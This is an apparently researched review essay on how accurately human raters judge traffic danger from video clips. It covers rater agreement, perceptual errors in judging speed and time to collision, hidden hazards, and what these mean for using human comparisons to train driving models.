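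In the first round, the raters had only a label and a short phrase for each level, and McClafferty and Walker asked for a gut rating. In one event, an oncoming car drifted towards the middle of the road. One rater gave it a 4 because the driver had reacted correctly and the speeds were moderate. Another gave it a 1 because the crash would have been severe, but noted that the driver seemed less concerned. The third gave it a 2 after estimating that there was less than a second between reaction and impact at over 40 mph.

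McClafferty and Walker then wrote a protocol. To reach a given level, an event had to exceed a minimum approach speed and meet one further condition, such as a higher approach speed or a low enough time to collision. Raters could also raise the level if one party was especially vulnerable, for example a pedestrian facing a lorry. A reference sheet helped them estimate distances, convert units and look up times to collision.

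| Round | Events | All three raters agreed | At least two agreed | All within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gut ratings | 76 | 22% | 75% | 66% |
| First protocol | 32 | 9% | 66% | 53% |
| Revised protocol | 32 | 25% | 94% | 75% |
| Final test | 100 | 32% | 85% | 77% |
| Picking levels at random | n/a | 6% | 63% | 34% |

The bottom row gives the expected result if three people each picked one of the four levels at random, with equal probability. Two of the three would often agree by chance, and when the raters first used the protocol, two of them agreed only slightly more often than that. They said afterwards that they had spent much of that round working out how to estimate the quantities.

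For the revised version, McClafferty and Walker added a one-page chart of the criteria and 17 sample events with ratings and explanations. They also specified when in the event to measure speed, and told the raters not to spread their ratings evenly across the four levels. Agreement then rose well above that of the gut ratings. The chart and examples may not account for the whole increase, since the raters also had more practice, each round used different events, and a new rater had replaced one of the original three after the gut ratings.

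Even in the final test, all three raters chose the same level for only a third of the events. They agreed least about conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, who are the most likely to be injured in a crash. The highest and lowest ratings for these conflicts were 1.5 levels apart on average, compared with 0.7 for rear-end conflicts. McClafferty and Walker suggest that the conflicts with poor agreement were more varied and complex, and often harder to see from the car's cameras.

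Some of this disagreement would disappear if raters compared events instead of scoring each one, because a rater who is equally lenient about every event still puts them in the same order as a strict rater. McClafferty and Walker list ten events from the gut ratings to illustrate how far the raters could differ, and in nine of them the same rater gave the mildest score or tied for it.

Training also led the raters to report relying more on the numbers and less on their gut reactions. The higher agreement is therefore partly agreement about how to do a calculation with the help of instruments. Someone watching two short clips has no speed chart and would have to judge speed and time to collision by eye, which people may not do well from a screen.

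### Raters from different regions

The Virginia Tech raters worked in the same laboratory, but a developer who recruits raters online may get people who learned to drive in very different traffic. In *Risk perception* (Bazilinskyy, Eisma and colleagues, 2020), 800 people from 71 countries watched 16 one-minute dashcam videos and pressed a key whenever they felt the situation was becoming risky. The videos came from India, Venezuela, the United States and Western Europe, and showed ordinary driving in good weather.

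The researchers tested two ideas about familiarity. Drivers might be better at spotting the hazards of their own region, or they might be so used to those hazards that they no longer find them risky. They found examples of both. When the car approached a stationary vehicle straddling two lanes on an Indian highway, participants from India were less likely to press the key than those from the United States or Venezuela. In a Venezuelan city, however, participants from Venezuela were better than others at detecting some inconspicuous roadworks.

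Overall, participants from the United States pressed the key more often than those from India or Western Europe. The groups were small (79 people from the United States, 75 from Venezuela, 52 from India and 32 from Western Europe) and differed in more than region. For example, 44% of the Indian participants mainly travelled by motorcycle, compared with 1% of the Americans.

People from different countries may see the same hazard but differ in how serious it must be before they report it. In a 2019 study by Ventsislavova and colleagues, cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, drivers from China responded to 70% of the hazards in a video test, compared with 80% for drivers from Spain and 85% for drivers from the United Kingdom. When the researchers instead stopped the videos and asked what would happen next, all three groups did equally well.

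A comparison query removes this difference if a rater's threshold is higher for every hazard, but not if the rater has become used to one kind of hazard. Suppose one clip shows a car passing close to a motorcycle and the other shows it waiting behind. A rater who is used to motorcycles squeezing past may not think the close pass is worth avoiding. Two groups of raters could then choose opposite clips, with high agreement within each group. Helou and colleagues partly avoided this problem by requiring driving experience in North America, but their raters could still have shared whatever habits are common there.

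The key presses do not show which group was right. The Indian participants reported an average of 0.79 accidents over three years and the Americans 0.15. This difference fits the idea that people can get used to real danger, but it could also reflect the greater danger of riding a motorcycle or of the roads.

### From agreement to validity

The 1984 study's highly consistent ratings correlated only moderately, at 0.43 to 0.66, with an objective measure of how severe the conflicts were. Random error in the ratings cannot explain correlations this low, because even ratings with the study's lowest reliability, 0.82, could in principle correlate at about 0.9 with a perfectly measured quantity. The observers were consistently judging something that only partly overlapped with the objective measure.

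The raters may have been responding to something that the objective measure left out. Yastremska-Kravchenko describes a large 2021 study by Johnsson and colleagues of cyclists and turning vehicles in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Low thresholds for time to collision identified the conflicts that observers considered severe, but 95% of the events below the thresholds were false alarms. In these events, the cyclist and the driver had seen each other well in advance and adjusted their speeds and paths. Observers can recognise that such an encounter is controlled, which a formula based on time to collision cannot show.

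Yastremska-Kravchenko concludes that human judgement is probably closer to true severity than many objective measures, although there is no definitive proof. The argument is plausible, but calling the events false alarms assumes that the observers were right. If some of those cyclists and drivers had less control than they appeared to, the danger the formula detected was real.

Researchers can settle such questions with an independent measure of risk, and when they have used one, the results have varied widely. In *What's the Risk?* (2014), Charlton, Starkey and colleagues showed videos of rural roads to 69 drivers in New Zealand, who turned a small wheel to indicate how safe they felt from moment to moment. The researchers compared these ratings with official road safety scores, which are calculated from features such as lane width, bends and roadside hazards.

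Across 77 places in the videos, the correlation between the drivers' ratings and the risk scores was 0.08, which is almost no relationship. Without the 20 junctions, it rose to 0.77. The drivers judged risk well on most of the road, but their ratings did not reflect the high risk scores at junctions. Compared with the scores, they also underrated the risk from narrow shoulders, ditches and poles close to the road, and overrated the risk from bends and narrow lanes.

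The official scores describe a road's design and only estimate its risk. Charlton and colleagues also chose videos with as little traffic as possible, so their results do not contradict the evidence that people recognise a near miss between a car and a cyclist. But the results show that a whole group of drivers can underrate the same kind of place.

Charlton and colleagues also describe a 1980 study by Watts and Quimby, in which 60 drivers rated the risk along a 16-mile rural route. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.37 with risk calculated from crash records and the drivers' speeds. The five places that the drivers rated most dangerous had no recorded crashes. The drivers may have been wrong about these places, or people may have driven carefully enough there to avoid crashing despite the danger.

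### Police reports and the Dutch technique

A 1992 study by Svensson is the most direct evidence that ratings of danger in conflicts predict crashes. It was part of the validation of the Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique, which finds dangerous junctions by observing serious conflicts. According to Yastremska-Kravchenko, Svensson compared ways of selecting conflicts, including thresholds for speed and time to collision and a subjective rating of danger. In data from several hundred junctions, the conflicts selected by the danger rating correlated most strongly with police-reported accidents.

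This is valuable because the police records did not come from the observers. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (2018), a manual for the method, points out that accidents are partly random, so even a perfect rater would not match the records exactly. A junction that averages two accidents a year will, by chance alone, have none in about one year in seven, and four or more about equally often.

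But the correlation is across junctions, and people answering a comparison query judge single trajectories. A junction with more traffic will tend to have more dangerous-looking conflicts and more accidents. Even if a fixed share of the encounters at each junction were picked at random, the number picked would probably correlate with accidents. Johnsson and colleagues suspected a similar problem with one of their measures of closeness, which seemed to reflect the amount of traffic more than the risk.

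Traffic volume does not obviously explain why danger ratings did better than the fixed thresholds at the same junctions. The observers may well have noticed something that speed and time to collision do not capture. However, this would show only that their ratings helped to rank junctions. The ratings could help even if the observers regularly misjudged one type of event, provided that type was rare or about equally common at all the junctions.

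Researchers at Lund University, the home of the Swedish technique, disagree about how strong the evidence is that serious conflicts are linked to accidents. The university states on its website that large datasets have repeatedly shown a strong correlation between serious conflicts and police-reported accidents. Yastremska-Kravchenko, whose thesis is from Lund, writes that no validation study of such surrogate measures has yet been truly convincing.

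The early Dutch work instead compared untrained people's ratings with the measure used in DOCTOR, the Dutch technique for observing conflicts. Kruysse concluded that the ratings were a valid estimate of that measure. But DOCTOR includes an observer's subjective estimate of how likely injuries would be if the road users collided, so a correlation between the two is partly a correlation between two sets of human judgements.

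DOCTOR observers follow a standard procedure and base their scores on specific criteria, including the types of road user, their manoeuvres and whether the situation was under control. Untrained people come to similar conclusions without these rules, so the test is not completely circular. But the criteria also include whether anyone took evasive action. If evasive action is a misleading sign of danger in some events, the untrained raters and the DOCTOR observers could make the same mistake, and their ratings would still match.

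### A close pass with no braking

Suppose a film shows a cyclist crossing a road and a car driving through the same spot half a second later at 36 km/h. Neither brakes or swerves, and the car is 5 metres away when the cyclist clears its path. Their time to collision is never defined, because they are never on course to hit each other. But if the cyclist had been slightly more than half a second later and neither had reacted, the car would have hit the bicycle at 36 km/h.

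The danger depends on whether the driver was paying attention. A driver who had seen the cyclist early and was ready to brake could have avoided a crash even if the timing had been slightly different. If the driver was looking at a phone, only the timing prevented a crash. The two events could look identical on film, and neither would show the evasive action that raters use as a cue.

In Yastremska-Kravchenko and colleagues' model of all 1,003 choices, the odds that raters considered an event the more dangerous one were about five times as high if it involved evasive action and the events were equal on the other measures. Shortening the lowest T2 by 1.1 seconds had about the same effect. The lowest T2 in the close pass is 0.5 seconds, so on these figures raters would be about equally likely to choose it or an event in which someone braked and the lowest T2 was 1.6 seconds.

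Raters do not ignore close passes without evasive action. The lowest T2 was still an important predictor of their choices in pairs where at least one event lacked evasive action, although there were only 130 such choices, compared with 873 for pairs where both events included it. The higher odds for events with evasive action may also be partly justified, since people usually brake hard for a reason and a calm pass often means that both road users had the situation under control.

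But in many real crashes, the driver doesn't brake. Yastremska-Kravchenko cites a 2011 German study in which drivers had not braked in at least 30% of recorded crashes between cars and pedestrians. The near misses most like these crashes are close passes in which the driver never reacted, and raters are likely to underrate their danger.

Before raters see any clips, researchers can exclude near misses in which nobody takes evasive action. Virginia Tech's definition of a near-crash requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre, so a close pass without one does not qualify. The Indian study recommends that researchers consider leaving out interactions with no evasive action, partly to save time. Yet in its detailed example of a risky case, a pair of two-wheelers crossed at right angles at high speed and neither rider reacted.

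Strong evasive action can mislead people too. McClafferty and Walker warn that drivers often overreact or underreact, and say the size of the manoeuvre is a poor predictor of how urgent an event was. They tell raters to judge the risk itself instead of how severe the driver seemed to think it was.

Evasive action also has a different meaning when people compare driving clips. In the near-miss studies, raters judged events that had already become more or less dangerous, and hard braking was a sign that something had gone wrong. The trajectories in a comparison query start from the same scene, so braking may make one of them safer. For example, the car in clip A might pass half a second behind a cyclist without slowing, while the car in clip B brakes firmly and leaves a gap of three seconds. A rater who takes braking as a sign of danger could then vote for clip A, the riskier drive.

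## What a screen shows of speed, distance and time to collision

To discount the braking, a rater has to work out when the car would have hit something without it. The clip doesn't show that crash, so the rater has to imagine how the motion would have continued from the speeds and distances on the screen. Psychologists have tested how well people can do this, mostly with cars and balls shown on monitors or in virtual reality.

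### Estimating contact from a growing image

When an object comes straight towards a viewer at constant speed, its image grows in a way that gives the time of contact:

time to collision = width of the image ÷ rate at which the width grows

A car that is 40 metres away and closing at a steady 10 metres per second will arrive in 4 seconds. At 40 metres, its image is widening by a quarter of its width per second. Dividing the image's width by its rate of growth gives the same 4 seconds, so the viewer doesn't need to know the distance or the speed. In principle the size of the screen doesn't matter either, because a smaller picture reduces the width and its growth by the same proportion.

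Researchers test whether people can use this information by showing them an approaching object for a few seconds, hiding it, and asking them to press a button at the moment it would have arrived. Leblond, Baurès and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual estimation of Time-to-contact*, used this task with 20 students, who watched a ball approach along a corridor and vanish between 0.75 and 3 seconds before contact. When the ball moved silently at constant speed, the students pressed the button 0.19 seconds early on average.

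### Neglect of acceleration

People do much worse when the object speeds up. In *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration* (2023), Wessels, Hecht and colleagues placed 20 people at the edge of a virtual street in Berlin. A car approached for 3.5 seconds and vanished when it was between 1 and 5 seconds away. It kept a constant speed in half the trials and accelerated from 10 to 28 km/h before vanishing in the other half. Participants knew that some cars would accelerate and that they should imagine the acceleration continuing.

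Their estimates for the accelerating car were almost identical to those for a car that had been doing 28 km/h all along and vanished at the same distance. They had apparently used the car's final speed and ignored the fact that it was rising. The formula for this error is:

estimate = true arrival time + acceleration × (true arrival time)² ÷ (2 × current speed)

A car travelling at 28 km/h and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared seems to need about 4.2 seconds to arrive when it will take 3, and 8.2 seconds when it will take 5.

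The usual definition of time to collision also assumes constant speed, so viewers who ignore acceleration may estimate that measure quite well. But they misjudge when the car would actually arrive, which matters more to anyone in its path.

Wessels and colleagues then tried to reduce the error with training. In a second block of 180 trials, the participants saw after each press how many seconds early or late they were. The average size of their errors fell from 1.08 to 0.57 seconds, and was 0.69 seconds in a final block without feedback. But they had only learned to press sooner whenever the car vanished far away, whether or not it was accelerating. This improved their estimates for accelerating cars but worsened them for distant cars moving at a steady 28 km/h. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice alone may explain the improvement. The training lasted less than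 a day, and longer training might help more. Leblond and colleagues also gave feedback after every trial, but their students still pressed 0.27 seconds late on average when the silent ball accelerated.

The error reverses when a car brakes. In *Camera–Monitor Systems as An Opportunity to Compensate for Perceptual Errors*, Wögerbauer, Hecht and Wessels (2023) showed 44 students cars that were accelerating, braking or keeping a constant speed when they vanished. The distances and final speeds were the same in all three conditions, and the students' estimates of arrival time differed little between them. A car that is 45 metres away at 60 km/h and braking at 2 metres per second squared will arrive in about 3.4 seconds, but someone who ignores the braking will expect it in 2.7.

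In a comparison query, both errors could favour the clip with the bolder driving. A car that accelerates into a gap seems to have more time before a collision than it does, while a car that has just started to brake for a pedestrian seems to have less. The second error shrinks as the braking goes on, because the car's current speed falls. Viewers can notice that a car is braking and still not allow for it when they judge how much time is left. Wessels and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected changes in speed about 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and a study in which pedestrians were more likely to cross when a car slowed down to let them.

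### Size and contrast

Large objects seem to arrive sooner than small ones. In their first experiment, Wögerbauer and colleagues showed 18 students cars approaching at constant speed, as seen in a monitor that replaces a wing mirror. On average, the students estimated that a car of normal size would arrive in 2.87 seconds and the same car at three times the size in 2.40 seconds, although the true times were identical. In the second experiment, a car at a third of its normal size seemed to take 3.43 seconds to arrive, compared with 3.19 for a normal one.

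If this carries over to traffic, raters will tend to think a collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist is further off than one with a lorry, even when the time to collision is the same. The effect may be small for ordinary vehicles, since enlarging the car by half made no statistically significant difference in the first experiment.

Picture quality also affects how soon people expect a collision. Hecht, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating time-to-contact when vision is impaired*, found that blur and simulated snowfall made people expect contact sooner. A pale, half-transparent layer that reduced contrast and brightened the picture made them expect it later. A washed-out video could therefore make a collision seem less imminent.

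Comparing two clips removes part of the problem, because both normally show the same vehicles at the same picture quality, so a lorry that looks too close in one also looks too close in the other. But suppose a car has to pass between an oncoming lorry and a cyclist, and it passes closer to the lorry in one clip and closer to the cyclist in the other. The error about size then biases viewers towards the clip that leaves more room for the lorry.

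People may also be better at driving than at judging the motion of other vehicles. Mathieu, Bootsma and colleagues found that the size and type of approaching vehicles affected people's judgements of when the vehicles would reach an intersection, but the same biases did not appear in how people crossed it. This weakens the argument that years of safe driving qualify someone to rate clips. A driver can keep adjusting speed as a gap opens or closes, while a rater must judge recorded motion without being able to change it.

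### How small a difference viewers can detect

A rater only has to rank two clips, so a general tendency to press early or late matters less than the smallest difference a viewer can detect. Sudkamp, Bocian and Souto (2021), in *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, measured that difference for a pedestrian's view. Fifteen people, including two of the researchers, watched two cars on a monitor approach a crossing, one after the other. Each car was visible for 3 seconds and then vanished. In one session, the participants said which car would have arrived first, and in another, which was faster. One car in each pair always travelled at 50 km/h and vanished 3.04 seconds before arrival.

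The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and defined the threshold as half the distance between the points where the curve reached 25% and 75%. Someone with no bias towards either car would judge a difference of that size correctly 75% of the time. The average threshold was 18 km/h for speed. For arrival time, it was 0.72 seconds in the paper's results and 0.74 in its discussion.

Suppose the time to collision falls to 1.3 seconds in one clip and 1.7 seconds in another. By the common threshold of 1.5 seconds, only the first is a near miss. If errors follow a normal distribution, and 0.74 seconds is the difference that viewers judge correctly 75% of the time, the calculation is:

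- spread of the errors: 0.74 ÷ 0.674 = 1.10 seconds
- size of the difference relative to that spread: 0.4 ÷ 1.10 = 0.36
- share of correct rankings: 64%

Here 0.674 is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a cumulative normal curve reaches 75%. Using 0.72 seconds raises the result only to 65%.

This estimate may be too pessimistic for such short times, because Sudkamp and colleagues measured the threshold at an arrival time of around 3 seconds, where it was 24% of that time. If the threshold were also 24% at 1.5 seconds, it would be 0.36 seconds, and viewers would rank the two clips correctly about 77% of the time. The experiment used only one reference time, so it cannot show whether the percentage stays the same at shorter times.

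By the same calculation, people would correctly pick the faster car 65% of the time when comparing one at 50 km/h with one at 60 km/h, although the faster car needs 44% more distance to brake.

If these errors were independent, a majority of 11 raters, each with a 64% chance of being right, would rank the clips correctly about 83% of the time. But Sudkamp and colleagues also found that viewers relied too much on distance when judging arrival times. A car 60 metres away at 72 km/h will arrive in 3 seconds, and one 30 metres away at 27 km/h will arrive in 4. People who go by distance will expect the nearer car first, and a majority vote would not correct an error that the raters share.

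Cleaning the data can make a shared error harder to find. For *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), researchers collected 141,628 ratings of short clips from 2,164 people recruited online. They excluded people who had finished implausibly fast, and removed sequences of ratings that didn't fit the group's pattern for the same event. The second step removes careless answers, but it could also remove the answers of someone who judged a speed correctly when most others did not.

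The roadside thresholds don't transfer directly to clips filmed from a driver's view. The pedestrian stood still and saw one car approach at a slant on an otherwise empty road. On the monitor, the front of a car 50 metres away filled about half the angle it would fill in real life. In a driver's view, the whole scene streams past, which gives more clues about the car's own speed but also mixes the car's motion with that of other road users.

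### The view from the driver's seat

In *An investigation of perceived vehicle speed from a driver's perspective*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2017) tested how well people judge speed from the driver's view. Thirty people, 13 of whom had never driven, watched 192 five-second clips recorded from cars in the Boston area and estimated each car's speed. They overestimated low speeds and underestimated high ones, so the difference between a slow and a fast clip seemed smaller than it was. The non-drivers underestimated high speeds more than the drivers did, and did worse on wide roads. Some drivers said they had used the dashed lane markings to judge speed.

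Viewers estimated speed less accurately when the picture was larger. When it filled as much of their field of vision as the real scene would have, they underestimated speed by an average of 4.6 mph (7 km/h). At 38% of that size, the average error was 0.8 mph. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because people are more used to watching small pictures. Raters who watch clips on different screens could get different impressions of speed, although a rater who sees both clips on the same screen can still rank them.

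Surrounding traffic also affects how fast a drive looks. In *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving* (Ju and Wallraven, 2023), 78 students watched seven two-minute videos filmed from cars on the Nürburgring race track, with the speedometers covered. Video 4, which contained the most overtaking, got the most votes for fastest (35), although its average speed of 139 km/h was only the fifth highest. The video with the highest average speed, 161 km/h, got 27 votes.

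The students moved a joystick to rate risk throughout the videos, then watched them again and rated speed. In all seven videos, rated speed peaked on a straight, while rated risk peaked in a bend as the gap to a car in front shrank. The viewers evidently did not equate risk with speed, and a shrinking gap is a sensible reason for concern. But the researchers had no measure of actual risk to check the ratings against, and driving on a race track at these speeds is very different from passing a parked van.

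A forward camera also leaves out much of what a driver can see. *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) stitched together the forward, side and mirror views from 113 recorded clips and showed them to 20 licensed drivers on three screens. This gives raters a view closer to the driver's, but people recruited online do not have the equipment for it at home.

### Video and real rides

Conchillo, Nunes and other researchers in Madrid asked 36 people to estimate speeds from 40 to 140 km/h, both while riding in a real car and while watching video (*Estimación de la velocidad de un automóvil mediante coche real e imágenes*, 1999). The errors changed with speed, but in different ways in the car and on video. A developer therefore can't correct for the screen by adding the same number of kilometres per hour to every estimate.

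Some errors occur both in a real car and on video. In *Serial dependence of a car's arrival time*, 40 people estimated arrival times in both settings. In each, their answers leaned towards their previous answers and away from the arrival times they had just experienced. If the same happens with ratings, a moderately close pass could get a milder score after a very close one. This is more of a concern when labellers score trajectories one at a time than when they compare two clips of the same scene, but comparisons have their own order effect. In Sudkamp and colleagues' experiment, viewers tended to judge that the second car they saw was faster and would arrive sooner.

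### The view from above

A bird's-eye view makes some of these judgements simpler, because distances appear at a fixed scale and speed is movement across the picture. Sudkamp and colleagues note that people can usually detect speed differences of 5% to 12% between simple moving shapes, compared with 38% for the approaching cars in their study, and they think the slanting view was partly responsible. If so, raters should find it easier to compare speeds from above. But a car seen from above doesn't grow as it gets closer, so the rater has to compare the gap with the closing speed. People also look tiny. A cyclist 60 centimetres wide takes up less than 1% of the width of a picture that spans 100 metres.

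Pohl and colleagues' survey suggests that this can matter. They redrew recorded street scenes as simplified overhead maps showing the cars, pedestrians and cyclists that a perception system had detected. They specified two trajectories for each of seven scenes. A program ranked each pair first by whether the trajectories avoided collisions and driving on walkways, then by how close they ended to the target, and then by path length, with shorter paths preferred. Twenty-one participants saw an explanation of the symbols before they voted.

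| Difference between the two trajectories | Votes that matched the rule |
|---|---|
| One hits a car | 21 of 21 |
| One drives over a walkway | 21 of 21 |
| One hits a pedestrian | 20 of 21 |
| One takes a longer route to the target | 19 of 21 |
| One stops short of the target | 15 of 21 |
| Both miss the target, one by more | 15 of 21 |
| One hits a cyclist | 13 of 20 |
| All scenes | 124 of 146 (84.9%) |

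In the four scenes where one trajectory was unsafe, 75 of 83 votes (90%) went to the other one. But 7 of 20 people chose the trajectory that hit the cyclist. Pohl and colleagues think these participants more likely failed to see the cyclist properly than accepted the collision, since almost nobody chose to hit the car or the pedestrian.

The trajectory that hit the cyclist in that scene was the longer one, which supports this explanation a little because a wish to save distance does not explain the votes. The way the videos show a crash may also have contributed. A collision appears only as two overlapping outlines, and in the first scene the car that hits another vehicle still reaches its target. If everyone who missed the cyclist picked a trajectory at random, the 7 votes would imply that about 14 of the 20 had missed it. This estimate is rough because something else about the trajectory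 may have attracted people. With so few votes, the share of similar viewers who would choose the collision could plausibly be between 15% and 59%.

A learning algorithm would learn a preference for risk from such votes, as happened with the participant in Bıyık and Sadigh's study who mistook some collisions for near misses. It was also unclear in some of the rendered videos in *The Reasonable Crowd* whether a collision had occurred.

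The 84.9% is weak evidence that people put safety first. Pohl and colleagues report that a rule which puts reaching the target before safety matches the same number of votes, because no scene made people choose between the two. They recommend adding scenes that force this choice.

The survey also does not test whether people can judge time to collision from an overhead view. All the other road users stand still, and the program does not model the car's speed or braking. Participants had to notice whether the car's path ran into something, which is much easier than judging how close a moving car came to a moving cyclist. Because the survey has only one pair of trajectories for each type of problem, it cannot separate the effect of hitting a cyclist from the effect of how that scene was drawn.

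### Displays that make danger easier to judge

Developers can add information to a clip when the picture alone conveys it poorly. In *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation*, Wessels and Oberfeld (2024) put a light band around the windscreen of a virtual car and told 26 people that it would light up whenever the car accelerated. The band did not show how strongly the car was accelerating. With the light, participants expected accelerating cars to arrive sooner, and most of the error that had grown with the car's distance disappeared.

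Wessels and Oberfeld also describe earlier experiments in which the sound of a combustion engine made estimates for accelerating cars more accurate, while the sound of an electric car helped much less. Leblond and colleagues added a steady tone that grew louder as the ball approached, which reduced the average error for accelerating balls only from 0.27 to 0.21 seconds. Sound seems to help most when it changes with the engine's effort, so a silent clip may lack a useful cue.

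Viewers tend to expect an accelerating car too late, so Wögerbauer and colleagues made it seem to arrive sooner by gradually enlarging it to three times its normal size as it approached. On average, viewers expected the car 1.70 seconds too late without the enlargement and 0.03 seconds too late with it. This method suits a mirror display, but in a driving clip the enlarged car would also appear to leave less room on either side.

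Extra graphics can also change how dangerous a drive looks. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), online participants rated videos of real automated driving. They thought an accident was more likely and would be more dangerous when the video showed errors in the car's computer-vision display. That judgment is reasonable if the car was about to act on the error, but a harmless flicker on the display might alarm raters too.

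In a simulator, the developer knows every speed and distance and could show the time to collision on the clip. Raters would no longer have to estimate it, but their votes might then mostly repeat the number shown. They could still judge how much delay or discomfort a larger safety margin is worth. The number would also not account for possible hazards that are out of view, such as a child standing behind a van.

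## Whether raters notice hazards that are hidden from view

A hidden hazard is a road user or obstacle that may be present but is blocked from view. Research papers also call such hazards occluded, latent or covert. For example, a child who might be standing behind a van is a hidden hazard even when nobody is there, because the viewer cannot rule out the possibility.

Other hazards are in view but hard to see, because they are small or the scene is dark. The cyclist whom some of Pohl and colleagues' participants apparently missed was very small in the picture. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) found that 48 people in a simulator detected hazards earlier by day than after dark. A larger or brighter picture makes such hazards more visible, but it cannot reveal a child behind a van. The rater has to notice the van and think about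 what it could hide.

Blocked views contribute to many filmed crashes. In *Public Crash Video Evidence for Adapting Euro NCAP Intersection Scenarios*, Czarnecki (2026) reviewed 100 videos of crashes at junctions, nearly all in the United States. In 41 of them, two cars drove straight across each other's paths, and something blocked the view in 24 of those 41. The videos came from a website of user-submitted footage, so surprising crashes may be over-represented. Czarnecki also cites a study of a Chinese crash database that found obstructions in only about 10% of cases.

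### Choosing a speed before anyone appears

A driver has to choose a speed for passing the van before knowing whether anyone is behind it. The highest speed that still allows a stop follows from the stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

With the reaction time and braking assumed in the first van example, a car can stop within 12 metres at speeds up to about 28 km/h, and within 6 metres at speeds up to about 16 km/h. The highest speed at which the car could stop in time depends on how close to it a child could step out, whether or not one does.

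How much it is worth slowing down depends on how likely a child is to step out. Driving 30 metres at 20 km/h instead of 40 km/h takes 2.7 seconds longer. If a child steps out once in 10,000 passes, slowing down adds 7.5 hours of delay for every crash it prevents. Outside a school, where a child might step out once in 500 passes, it adds about 22 minutes. In both places, almost every clip would show the car slowing down and no child stepping out.

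Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, built this principle into training data. They inserted a vehicle and a pedestrian hidden behind it into digital reconstructions of real streets, then made a second version of each scene without the pedestrian. A rule-based program demonstrated how to drive in both versions, slowing before it reached the vehicle and stopping only if the pedestrian emerged.

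After training on these demonstrations, a driving model called ReCogDrive avoided a predicted collision in 76.5% of the tests, up from 39.0%. It learned to slow before reaching the vehicle, but its braking after the pedestrian appeared was still limited. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from caution before the pedestrian was visible.

A driving model can also be too cautious. When Luo and colleagues left the pedestrian-free scenes out of the training, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. Human comparisons could help determine how much slowing is enough, provided that raters understand why the car slows.

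The same reasoning applies to a road that disappears over a crest. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulated such a road with and without a stationary vehicle on the far side. The paper's planner slowed down in advance so that it could stop in time if the vehicle was there. A simpler planner that relied on an emergency filter could also stop just in time, but when the road was clear it accelerated rapidly until the filter held it back again.

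### How hazard tests work

The hazard perception test is one of two main kinds of film test that psychologists use to measure how well people notice developing hazards. People respond as soon as they spot a hazard. In *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response*, Sun and Hua (2019) showed 24 clips to 40 novice and 35 experienced drivers in Dalian, China. The clips lasted 10 to 16 seconds and showed the view from the driver's seat. Participants clicked a mouse when they detected something that might lead to a collision.

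Three expert drivers defined a response window of 2 to 4.5 seconds for each clip. It opened when the hazard first became detectable and closed when evasive action could no longer prevent a crash. Sun and Hua calculated the share of hazards each person responded to and the average delay.

People may click late because they have a high threshold for reporting hazards, rather than because they noticed the hazard late. A hazard prediction test avoids this ambiguity because the film stops and participants predict what happens next. In *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, Wu, Sun and Gu (2021) showed clips of 9 to 16 seconds that cut to black a few hundred milliseconds after the hazard began to develop. Participants had up to 90 seconds to write down what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next. Each of the three answers earned 0, 1 or 2 points,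 for a maximum of 6 per clip.

In the final 20-clip version, 54 novices averaged 3.44 points and 47 experienced drivers averaged 4.65. The gap was widest on the question about what would happen next, with averages of 0.88 and 1.40. But the experienced drivers were about ten years older. Experience accounted for 45% of the variation in total scores before the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, and for only 9% of the remaining variation afterwards.

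Performance on these tests is somewhat related to real driving. In the same study, people with more traffic violations in the past year tended to score lower (r = −0.28). *Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety*, a review, reports that slow responses on hazard perception tests are associated with both past and later crashes.

### Visible and hidden hazards compared

Half of Sun and Hua's clips contained a hazard that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian walking out in front of a stopped bus. Drivers responded to fewer of these hazards than of those that stayed in view, and they responded more slowly. The difference in speed was more pronounced, but the scoring method exaggerated it. When someone failed to respond, Sun and Hua entered a response time three standard deviations above the average of those who did respond, so every miss also counted as a slow response.

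In Sun and Hua's study, experienced drivers responded to more of both the hidden and visible hazards than novices did, and responded faster. Their advantage in speed was slightly smaller for hidden hazards. Crundall, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Some hazards are more attractive than others*, found a clearer weakness among learners in a car simulator, who were particularly likely to miss hazards hidden by their surroundings, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked truck. The results may differ because Sun and Hua's novices already had licences and an average of nine months' driving experience.

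People who notice a hazard early do not always slow down. In Crundall and colleagues' simulator, only driving instructors adjusted their speed when they noticed a hazard early, and only for some types of hazard. Similarly, a rater might notice that the van blocks the view without concluding that the car should slow down.

Professional drivers have trouble with hidden hazards too. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns*, tracked the eyes of 60 taxi drivers as they watched similar clips. Once a hazard became detectable, the drivers took longer to look at hidden ones than visible ones, and longer to respond once they were looking. The half who had been awake for at least 24 hours responded more slowly than the rested drivers to hidden hazards but faster to visible ones. More than 90% of the drivers responded to the hazard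 in every clip, so most did notice hidden road users once they emerged.

*Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study with 35 drivers, shows why hard braking is a poor sign of foresight. Drivers braked in 85.7% of encounters with hidden hazards and 66.7% of encounters with visible ones, but they braked earlier for visible hazards and were more likely to crash when the hazard was hidden. In one event, where a visible car changed lanes, the drivers who did not brake were already going more slowly than those who did.

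People take hidden hazards seriously once they know about them. After the clicking task, Sun and Hua replayed every clip and asked the same drivers to rate the risk from 1 to 5. The drivers had already seen someone emerge by then, and they rated the hidden hazards as riskier than the visible ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

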